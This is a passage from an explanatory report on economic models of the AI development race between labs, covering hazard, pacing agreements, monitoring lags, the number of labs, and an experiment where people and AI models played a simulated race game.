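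Gan models danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, and adds it up over the takeoff period. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.

Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both parts. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to danger at that level. If the first effect is larger, delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the "value of a month", where a value of 1% means the cumulative hazard falls by 0.01.

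A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

- ***N*** is the number of labs.
- ***r*** is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- **κ** measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win the prize, which is commercial leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, a head start of one month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a head start of a year multiplies them by about 2.5.
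- **π** is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to have if no catastrophe happens. Gan sets it at one half. The other half is what their businesses would be worth without the prize.

With three labs, the formula implies that a lab arriving a month later than planned loses 2.75% of its expected payoff. Discounting accounts for 0.25%. The lab's chance of winning also drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, and because the prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected payoff, that drop reduces the payoff by another 2.5%.

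The value of a month, however, applies when the whole industry slows. One lab's delay removes only a third as much hazard, so the value would have to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a lab would delay by itself.

If a common rule makes all three labs slow down together, they still arrive at the same time, so their odds of winning don't change. The delay also lowers hazard across the whole industry instead of a third of it. Discounting is then the only remaining reason not to delay, and the hurdle falls to 0.25%. If a month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by 5%, no lab would accept it alone, even though all three would be much better off if they all had to.

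**Takeoff in Gan's model**

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, if speed did not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
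| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row nearly halts capability research. Takeoff can still finish within six years under this rule only because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, and that better models keep making research more productive.

Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% when three labs race and 6% under the common rule. The difference comes from the contest for the prize and from each lab's neglect of the harm its speed does to the others. Removing the contest alone would cut the chance to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If labs first had to count all of the hazard their research adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's share depends on which force is removed first because each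 makes the other stronger. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65%.

### The number of labs

Adding labs raises both parts of the hurdle in Gan's formula, because each lab's delay removes a smaller share of the hazard and each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With one lab it equals the discount rate, as it does when several labs are bound by a common rule. In this model, labs under such a rule would therefore go as slowly as a monopolist, which has no competitive reason to hurry, so nobody has to eliminate a rival to slow down.

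These figures rest on the assumption that adding a lab does not add danger if every lab keeps to the same speed. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The contest part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs, and beyond that each lab may spend less on research. The industry's total risk still rises with each lab from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

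*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Gan assumes that each lab's computing power stays the same regardless of how many labs there are. Here, firms share a fixed pool of resources and divide them between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This is Tan's cancellation effect again, and it has the same weakness, since it assumes the other firms will keep racing.

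Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. Limiting access to chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are only a few labs.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that persuading teams to merge would usually make the race safer, and both newer models support that view. Having several frontier labs is good for customers, which is the usual argument for competition, but in these models each additional lab makes the race more dangerous.

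### One lab's restraint

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs commits to a slower pace and the other two respond as they like.

**One cautious lab compared with a common rule**

| Computing the cautious lab spends on research | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

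Without any restraint, all three labs spend 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab slows almost to a halt, that chance falls by 18 percentage points, a little over a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. But the cautious lab then has almost no chance of winning the prize, and its rivals' odds improve without any action on their part.

The rivals slow somewhat because, with only one serious competitor left, each gains less from a head start. Their response to a small slowdown is less certain. In Gan's model with *N* labs, rivals slow down in response if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's business without the prize, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs that threshold is zero, so if one slows slightly, the other always slows too. With three labs it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals do not react. With four labs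 it is 8.

This helps to reconcile Gan with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can benefit. By Gan's formula, this is most likely when there are few labs or the prize is very large. Even then, the first lab has to make its promise believable, because at the slower pace it would gain by speeding up again.

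Requiring labs to do more safety work helps less if they can still choose their speed. When Gan raises the share of computing that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, because delay now removes less danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and outside audits, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

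### If labs kept no secrets

Labs could also remove the incentive to race by publishing everything they learn about making models more capable as soon as they learn it. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, and the lab would face all the resulting danger. In Gan's model, labs that share everything choose the same pace as they would under a common rule.

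The result depends on labs publishing everything immediately. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that holds back its best findings regains a private reason to speed up. Gan's model also leaves out foreign labs, which could use the published work without publishing their own.

A narrower version may be more practical. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American labs, would require each lab to use a minimum share of its computing for safety research and publish nearly all the results. A lab that used this computing for capability research would pay for the research itself but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Labs could still race with the rest of their computing unless the government limited that too.

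### What the numbers depend on

Gan assumes, rather than shows, that labs race. He supposes that three racing labs put half of their computing into capability research, and then picks the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The 8.3% hurdle is the value of a month when labs go that fast, so it follows from the assumed speed. Without the contest, the hurdle would be only 0.75%. So if labs in this position did move that fast, something like a prize for being first would have to be driving them. The calculation does not show whether real labs are in this position.

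The danger is also an assumption. AI Futures Project chose the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies "for the sake of example". It says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control.

When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the value of a month at racing speed drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points rather than 69. At 10%, a month is worth only 0.63%. That is less than the 0.75% hurdle labs would face even if speed didn't improve their chance of winning, so they would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest. A common rule would still slow them, because 0.63% is more than 0.25%. Labs that consider catastrophe unlikely therefore have more reason to hurry, in contrast to Tan's result. Gan also cites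 a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk rules out endless racing.

The case for delay also depends on safety knowledge improving with time. Otherwise, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure, and in Gan's model even a common rule would let labs go as fast as they could. A very short takeoff causes a different problem, because no value of κ would make labs settle at the assumed pace if takeoff lasted less than about 13 months at full speed. In the nine-month case, a lab whose rivals chose that pace would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going at full speed.

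Gan leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during takeoff. A lab that slowed down could sell the computing power this freed, which would make slowing down easier than the formula implies. It could also lose customers to better models, which would make slowing down harder.

Perhaps the most important assumption in Gan's model is that a lab loses only its business and its chance of the prize in a catastrophe. Suppose a lab's leaders thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as that, because they and their families might die. Each reduction in hazard would be worth ten times as much to them, and the hurdle with three labs would fall from 8.3% to about 0.8% a month. That is close to the 0.75% at which labs take 55 months and face a 12% chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, the labs would slow down a great deal without any agreement. Racing could therefore make sense for a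 lab's shareholders and still be a mistake, in Grace's sense, for the people who run it.

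## Can two rival labs keep each other to a slower pace?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as agreeing, but adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant it, their labs' situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Their answers are weak evidence, since neither man had to act on what he said.

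Two labs that expect to compete for years might enforce an agreement to slow down without an outside enforcer, if each knows that breaking it would bring back the race.

### Restraint through threatened racing

Suppose two labs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly (3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 4 for racing alone). Each lab holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a lab values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

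A lab that keeps to the rule gets 3 in every round. A lab that breaks it gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, which is equivalent to getting 4(1 − δ) + δ every round, where δ is the discount factor. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if δ is 1/3 or more. If the rival needs *k* rounds to notice the breach, the cheating lab gets 4 for *k* rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With a delay of three rounds, δ has to be at least about 0.69. The labs therefore have to care about the future and detect each other's breaches quickly.

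The two labs also need an open-ended future. If both knew which round was the last, neither would have anything to lose by racing in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A contest that stops once one lab has a decisive strategic advantage does have a last round, although the labs might not know in advance which round it is.

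AI labs differ from these players in two ways. A lab that cheats keeps the stronger model it has built, while each round of a repeated game starts from the same position. Racing labs may also cause a disaster that ends the game for both.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In September 2026 the same two economists published a model with both features. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can change speed at any moment.

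- **Speed.** Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability.
- **Safety.** A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It stands for the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.
- **Disaster.** While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at hazard λ and end both firms' profits for good. On or below the threshold there is no danger.
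- **Profit.** A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance together.
- **Patience.** Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

The danger comes from having a system above the threshold, so a firm that pauses there stays exposed until safety catches up.

Their main theorem compares the hazard with two cutoffs. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the theorem uses the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

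| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot pace forever |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing from every position is not |

An equilibrium here must be stable from every position the firms could reach, including those where one firm is far ahead. Each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold.

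The lower cutoff comes from comparing what the two firms gain by racing together with what they risk. When both speed up from *g* to 1, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and both face the hazard λ. If λ is smaller than the extra growth, racing forever is worth more than pacing forever. Either firm can secure at least that value by racing, whatever its rival does. A racing firm sets the frontier, so the hazard is the same whether or not its rival also races, and its profits are higher if the rival stays slow. The rival therefore cannot deter it by threatening to race.

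The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader drops from speed 1 to speed *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, and competition does not ease because the rival keeps advancing. But while the leader is ahead, it sets the frontier, so its slower pace removes the danger. When λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival does not.

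Only a lab with a clear lead gets that gain. If two labs are level and one slows while the other races, the frontier moves at the racing lab's pace and the danger stays the same. High risk alone therefore doesn't give either lab a reason to slow down first.

### A worked case

Let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so the hazard lies between them.

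A stream of profit that starts at 1 and loses value at a net rate *k* is worth 1/*k*. Both labs discount profit at a rate of 3. If both pace, profit grows at 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profit grows at 1 but the risk of disaster adds 0.9 to the net rate, so racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.345. Both labs prefer joint pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium because neither can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone.

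Racing in this case brings a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time and makes disaster certain in the long run. Yet racing lowers each lab's value by only 14%, because an impatient firm cares little about profits it might lose later. Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster harms a firm only through lost profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

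The paper's own example uses the same values, except that the hazard rises steadily with distance and has an effective value of 0.9. One lab is on the threshold, a tenth of a unit ahead of its rival. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. If it paces until the rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, it gets about 0.340. If the rival instead starts pacing when it draws level, the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down therefore risks about 0.005 for a possible gain of about 0.025, so the leader should do it if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will join it.

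When labs try to pause can matter more than whether they trust each other. Once they are far enough above the threshold, a pause leaves them exposed to the hazard while their profits stay flat, so racing on becomes the better choice even if both would pause. With the constant hazard of 0.9, that point is about 0.06 units above the threshold, and two racing labs would reach it about 0.12 units of time after leaving the threshold. If today's labs are already well above what safety research can handle, this model gives much less reason to expect voluntary restraint.

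Faster safety research helps. If *g* were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so a hazard of 0.9 would rule out the racing equilibrium. But this depends on how the danger grows. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a lab can race.

### What deters a lab from speeding up

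In the pacing equilibrium, a lab that falls behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for it, if the threshold isn't too far below, and then both pace. If one lab in the worked case sped up while its rival kept pacing, it would gain extra profit growth of 1.0 and face a hazard of 0.9, a small improvement. But the rival races to catch up, which cuts the extra growth to 0.5 while the hazard stays at 0.9, so the lab that sped up is worse off than if it had kept pacing.

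The labs can also use a harsher arrangement, in which both pace but switch to racing forever if either departs from the agreed path. Fudenberg and Koh show that this sustains permanent pacing if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every point along the path and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The threat is credible because, as long as the hazard stays within that cutoff, racing is each lab's best reply to a rival that races.

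A permanent race is still a dangerous punishment to rely on. A false alarm could start one, and both labs would then want to return to pacing. If a lab expects its rival to forgive it, the threat is a weaker deterrent. The catch-up rule works better because it lets the labs resume pacing as soon as they are level.

Labs could also cooperate in a way that benefits both but carries the frontier above the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that two sufficiently patient firms may both earn more by taking long turns at racing, while the other waits, than by pacing. Each gives up some growth in the other's turn and makes up for it in its own. This requires *r* + λ to be less than α, which doesn't hold in the worked case, where the sum is 3.9 and α is 2.

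### How quickly must a lab see what its rival has built?

So far we have assumed that each lab sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, a lab can develop a model internally for months before outsiders know about it. Fudenberg and Koh call this delay the deployment lag, *L*. It is also a monitoring lag, because the rival can't see a new model until the lag has passed. Until then, the model also earns nothing and creates no danger.

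A lab that secretly starts to race gains a head start, because its rival keeps pacing for *L* units of time before it notices. In the worked case, the value of the cheating lab's profits falls at a net rate of 2.4 while the rival paces, and at 2.9 once the rival races too. Let *x* = exp(−2.4*L*), the fraction of value that is left when the rival reacts. Cheating is then worth

(1 − *x*)/2.4 + *x*/2.9.

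This equals 0.40, the value of pacing, when *x* is 0.232, which corresponds to a lag of about 0.61 units of time. With a longer lag, each lab gains by cheating, so pacing breaks down. The 0.61 and the other figures in the table are calculated from the paper's formulas; Fudenberg and Koh do not report them.

**Longest lag at which pacing survives (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5)**

| Constant hazard | Value of racing | Longest lag |
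|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | None, pacing fails even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

The more dangerous racing is, the less closely the labs have to watch each other. At moderate hazards, monitoring has to be very quick.

These units are not months, and nobody has measured α or β for real labs. One way to interpret 0.61 is by the size of the hidden lead. By the time its rival can react, the cheating lab has an internal model about 0.3 units beyond the agreed level. If deployed, that model would earn about 84% more than one at the agreed level. In this case, the agreed pace holds only if the rival can notice the cheating before the hidden lead would increase earnings by more than that.

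Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it from inside the lab. Better monitoring makes pacing possible over a wider range of hazards, but it does not guarantee that labs will choose it. In the version of the model with a lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short or long the lag is, even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because the labs start level and neither can reduce the danger alone.

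### Insolvency as impatience

A lab that might go bankrupt has less reason to care about distant profits. If it fails at a constant rate and its owners then get nothing, they discount its future profits at the ordinary rate plus the failure rate, as if they had become less patient. Neither paper includes bankruptcy, so applying the models to it is an inference.

In the September model, impatience either favours racing or has no effect on which equilibria exist. With a constant hazard, impatience does not change the cutoffs, because the extra growth and extra danger come at the same time and discounting reduces both. If *r* doubled from 3 to 6 in the worked case, the cutoffs would still be 0.5 and 1.0.

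However, the tolerable monitoring lag would fall from 0.61 to about 0.29, because a lab that cheats gains before its rival responds, and an impatient lab gives less weight to the response. When the hazard rises steadily, impatience also changes how racing compares with pacing, because the greatest danger comes late in the race and an impatient lab gives it less weight. In the paper's example, doubling *r* would lower the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.53, barely above the lower cutoff.

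*Racing to Ruin*, which came out in July, supports the same conclusion. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, only development creates danger, and news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. For one set of numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find that endless racing is an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. This limit is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it would fall to 7.5 units if the firms were half as patient.

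If the two labs differ in patience, the less patient one determines how close the monitoring has to be. OpenAI depends more on new funding than Anthropic does, so it would probably be the first to find cheating worthwhile if both faced the same dangers and markets.

How much pacing changes a lab's risk of bankruptcy may matter more than how high that risk is. In the worked case with instant monitoring, a lab prefers racing if pacing would raise its failure rate by more than 0.4 compared with racing. As with runway, a joint slowdown should do less harm than a lone pause and could even help, so financial weakness doesn't always discourage restraint.

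### When one lab is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a less hopeful account of the lab in second place. Roussel, Lauwaert and their co-authors model two states, a leader and a laggard, that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys. A state that pauses is safe but slower, so it may lose to a racing rival.

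The outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far ahead the leader is, and technological uncertainty reduces how much that gap determines who wins. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, and both states suffer it.

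The paper names four possible "worlds". Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. Trust is an assurance game, so the states could either both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 2) and uncertainty is 0.1, a value the paper uses.

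**Stable outcomes by the size of the lead**

| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Winner takes all (*W* = 1) | Loser keeps half (*W* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | 88% | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

When the winner takes everything, a small lead is worse than none. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but it won't accept a 62% chance of losing, so both race. At a gap of 0.2, racing gives the laggard only a 38% chance of winning, and the leader would rather keep its own development safe than race.

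The laggard also races in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, but it stops once it catches up. Their contest has no end point, so a lab can't win it for good by getting ahead. In the one-shot model, the first lab to reach superintelligence wins, and the laggard need not fear retaliation because there is no later round. Racing by the laggard may therefore lead to joint restraint if labs are competing for profits, but to disaster if they are competing for a decisive strategic advantage.

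The effect of *W* should carry over to labs. A lab that comes second in a commercial contest keeps customers and revenue, so its leaders have less reason to gamble on overtaking its rival. The effect can be large. In the right-hand column, where half the prize is at stake, both sides pause whenever one has a clear lead.

Other parts of the model fit labs less well. A government can order every developer in its country to stop, but a lab can bind only itself and must keep paying its bills. Labs also release AI models repeatedly and can respond to each other's choices. The paper acknowledges that its assumption of a single choice is unrealistic and that a model that unfolds over time would probably change when pausing is rational.

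### More labs and an uncertain threshold

Real labs have more than one rival. *Racing to Ruin* extends its basic argument for stopping to any number of firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops. The last firm still developing prefers to stop, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is less reliable when firms learn of a stop only after a delay. Gan also found that a lab needs a stronger reason to slow down as the number of rivals grows.

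Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models allows new entrants. In the September model, a newcomer would add no danger at first, because danger depends only on the most capable firm's position. But in the worked case, a newcomer that started half a unit behind two labs keeping to the slower pace, and raced, would catch them in one unit of time. It would then face the same choice as they do, with no history of cooperation. A pact between two leaders could slow the race for a while, but to last it would have to include any lab that caught up.

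The labs also have to know where the threshold is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it is public knowledge and that pacing along it carries no risk. In the worked case, pacing would still be the better joint choice if it carried a hazard of up to 0.4, compared with 0.9 for racing. Disagreement about the threshold is a bigger problem than a small residual risk. If Lab A thinks the threshold is lower than Lab B does, A may see a breach when B believes it is keeping to the agreed pace. If the labs have threatened to race permanently after any breach, that misunderstanding would start a race.

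### When the labs disagree about the risk

Both labs may agree on the threshold but disagree about how dangerous it is to cross. In the worked case, Lab A puts the hazard at 0.9 and Lab B puts it at 0.4. Lab A values racing at 0.345 and pacing at 0.40, so it would keep an agreement. Lab B values racing at 0.417, so it breaks the agreement even if Lab A can see everything it does. Lab A's threat to race in return doesn't deter Lab B, because Lab B prefers a joint race to pacing.

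If the labs are level, A's best reply is to race too, although it estimates that when both race, each lab's payoff is 0.345 rather than 0.40. If A is right about the hazard, B is mistaken about its own interest, and better monitoring won't correct that. Evidence that raised B's estimate of the hazard above 0.5 would help. But even if B's estimate rose to 0.6, B would keep to the slower pace only with a lag of 0.09 or less, while A could tolerate 0.61, so the lag would have to be short enough for B, the less worried lab.

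Lab A may also be unsure what Lab B believes. *Racing to Ruin* covers a similar case, in which each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. An optimist like Lab B would look much like that type from the outside. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. With intermediate trust, they could either stop together or race forever. With high trust, two willing firms are unlikely to race forever.

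Better monitoring can make a joint stop harder before it makes it easier. Suppose the firms plan to stop on the same date. Each is tempted to continue a little longer to check that the other has stopped. When news travels quickly, a firm loses little by waiting to check, so both may wait and neither stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. Stopping together is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, the firms always race. Below about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will see it and follow almost at once.

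## What do people and AI models do when they play an AI race?

Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, real players often don't work out the best reply to every move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports what people did in a simple race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. The players were about 28 years old on average, and 44% were from South Africa. Each ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against an anonymous rival, and the two could not communicate.

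### The rules

- **Moves.** In each round, both players choose at the same time. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps.
- **Earnings.** The companies share 4 points a round in proportion to their steps, and a safe company pays 1 point for its precautions.
- **Length.** The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it ends with a probability of 20%. The average is nine rounds, and no player knows which will be the last.
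- **Prize.** The company with the most steps at the end gets 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50.
- **Risk.** The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability is a maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of its moves that were unsafe. A company that loses the race faces no such risk.

A single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that never makes one. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, the player who makes that move wins by half a step and has a 6.7% chance of a setback. The player's expected payoff is 103 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the expected payoff is 99 points.

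Everyone who finished received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The bonus included the points from the race, at £2 per 100.

### What people did

After the first round, people chose the unsafe move 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. The higher rate at 10% is weak evidence that risk matters. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for players' backgrounds and for partners influencing each other. Domingos and Han also recruited the 10% group later, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

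The rival's last move mattered much more. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For someone who would otherwise play unsafe half the time, that would raise the chance to about 70%. Players had also chosen among six gambles before the race, and those who took bigger gambles were no more likely to race unsafely.

The evidence for the paper's title is less clear. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was behind raised its odds of an unsafe move by about a third. But the estimates suggest that among players who had just made an unsafe move, the leader was slightly more likely to make another. Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses behind these patterns in advance, including the response to the rival's last move, so the findings need to be replicated.

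Copying a rival can keep a race safe or make it dangerous. If two players start with a safe move and then always copy each other, they stay safe to the end. But if one of them departs from this with a single unsafe move, the other copies it a round later, the first copies that in turn, and unsafe moves alternate between them until the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh's catch-up rule avoids this cycle.

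Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, starting safe and then copying the rival, and starting unsafe and then copying the rival. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy. At 10% and 60%, players do best to start unsafe. If players nearly always adopt the more profitable strategy, the model predicts unsafe moves about 2% of the time at 90%, but people chose them 56% of the time. People responded to each other much as the copying strategies assume, but many started with an unsafe move.

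### What AI models did

In August 2026, a team that included Han gave the same game to seven AI models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Most were small, cheap models rather than their makers' strongest. Each played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The table gives the results for the OpenAI and Google models, with the figures for people after the first round.

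**Share of moves that were unsafe, by maximum risk**

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

In a given situation, several models made almost the same choice every time. Two of the Gemini models never played safe when the maximum risk was 10%. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%. Its average of 33% unsafe moves over the first five rounds suggests that it also stayed safe at 60%. People varied much more, and at every level of risk some nearly always played safe while others nearly always played unsafe.

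GPT-5.4 nano and people played unsafe at similar rates over the first five rounds (54% and 56%), but their choices followed different patterns. When the team used five facts about the race to predict a player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to people in this respect, at 51%, but it played unsafe only 22% of the time. It usually started cautiously, and two players that start cautiously and copy each other stay cautious. Two labs would need this same pattern to hold each other back. But two copies of one model tend to make the same move at the same time, which makes restraint easier than between rivals that think differently.

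The instructions also had a large effect. Some prompts described how much risk the company's executive would accept. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results therefore show how a model behaves under a particular prompt and are poor evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The team tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. When the team presented the same game through different stories, Qwen's share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. Stronger models may well understand the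 game better, but their choices alone can't show that they do.

The team then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4 nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, whereas danger does in Gan's theory. The races are weak evidence against the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of players.

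### Two firms, three firms and four

Economists have much better evidence on how the number of competitors affects restraint. In many experiments, each participant runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms' combined profit is highest when they all produce little, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms hold back without an explicit agreement. This is bad for customers, but it requires the same kind of mutual restraint as a slower AI race.

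Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total number of units (the numbers are invented). A firm that defects picks its most profitable output while the others still limit theirs. The last column gives the smallest discount factor at which the threat of competing forever would stop any firm from defecting, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

**Profit per firm in each round (invented numbers)**

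| Firms | All hold back | Firm that breaks ranks | All compete (Nash equilibrium) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20.25 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 9 | 14.06 | 5.76 | 0.61 |

A firm that stops cooperating raises its profit by an eighth when there are two firms, by a third with three and by more than half with four. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises less, because competing forever also costs each firm more when there are more firms.

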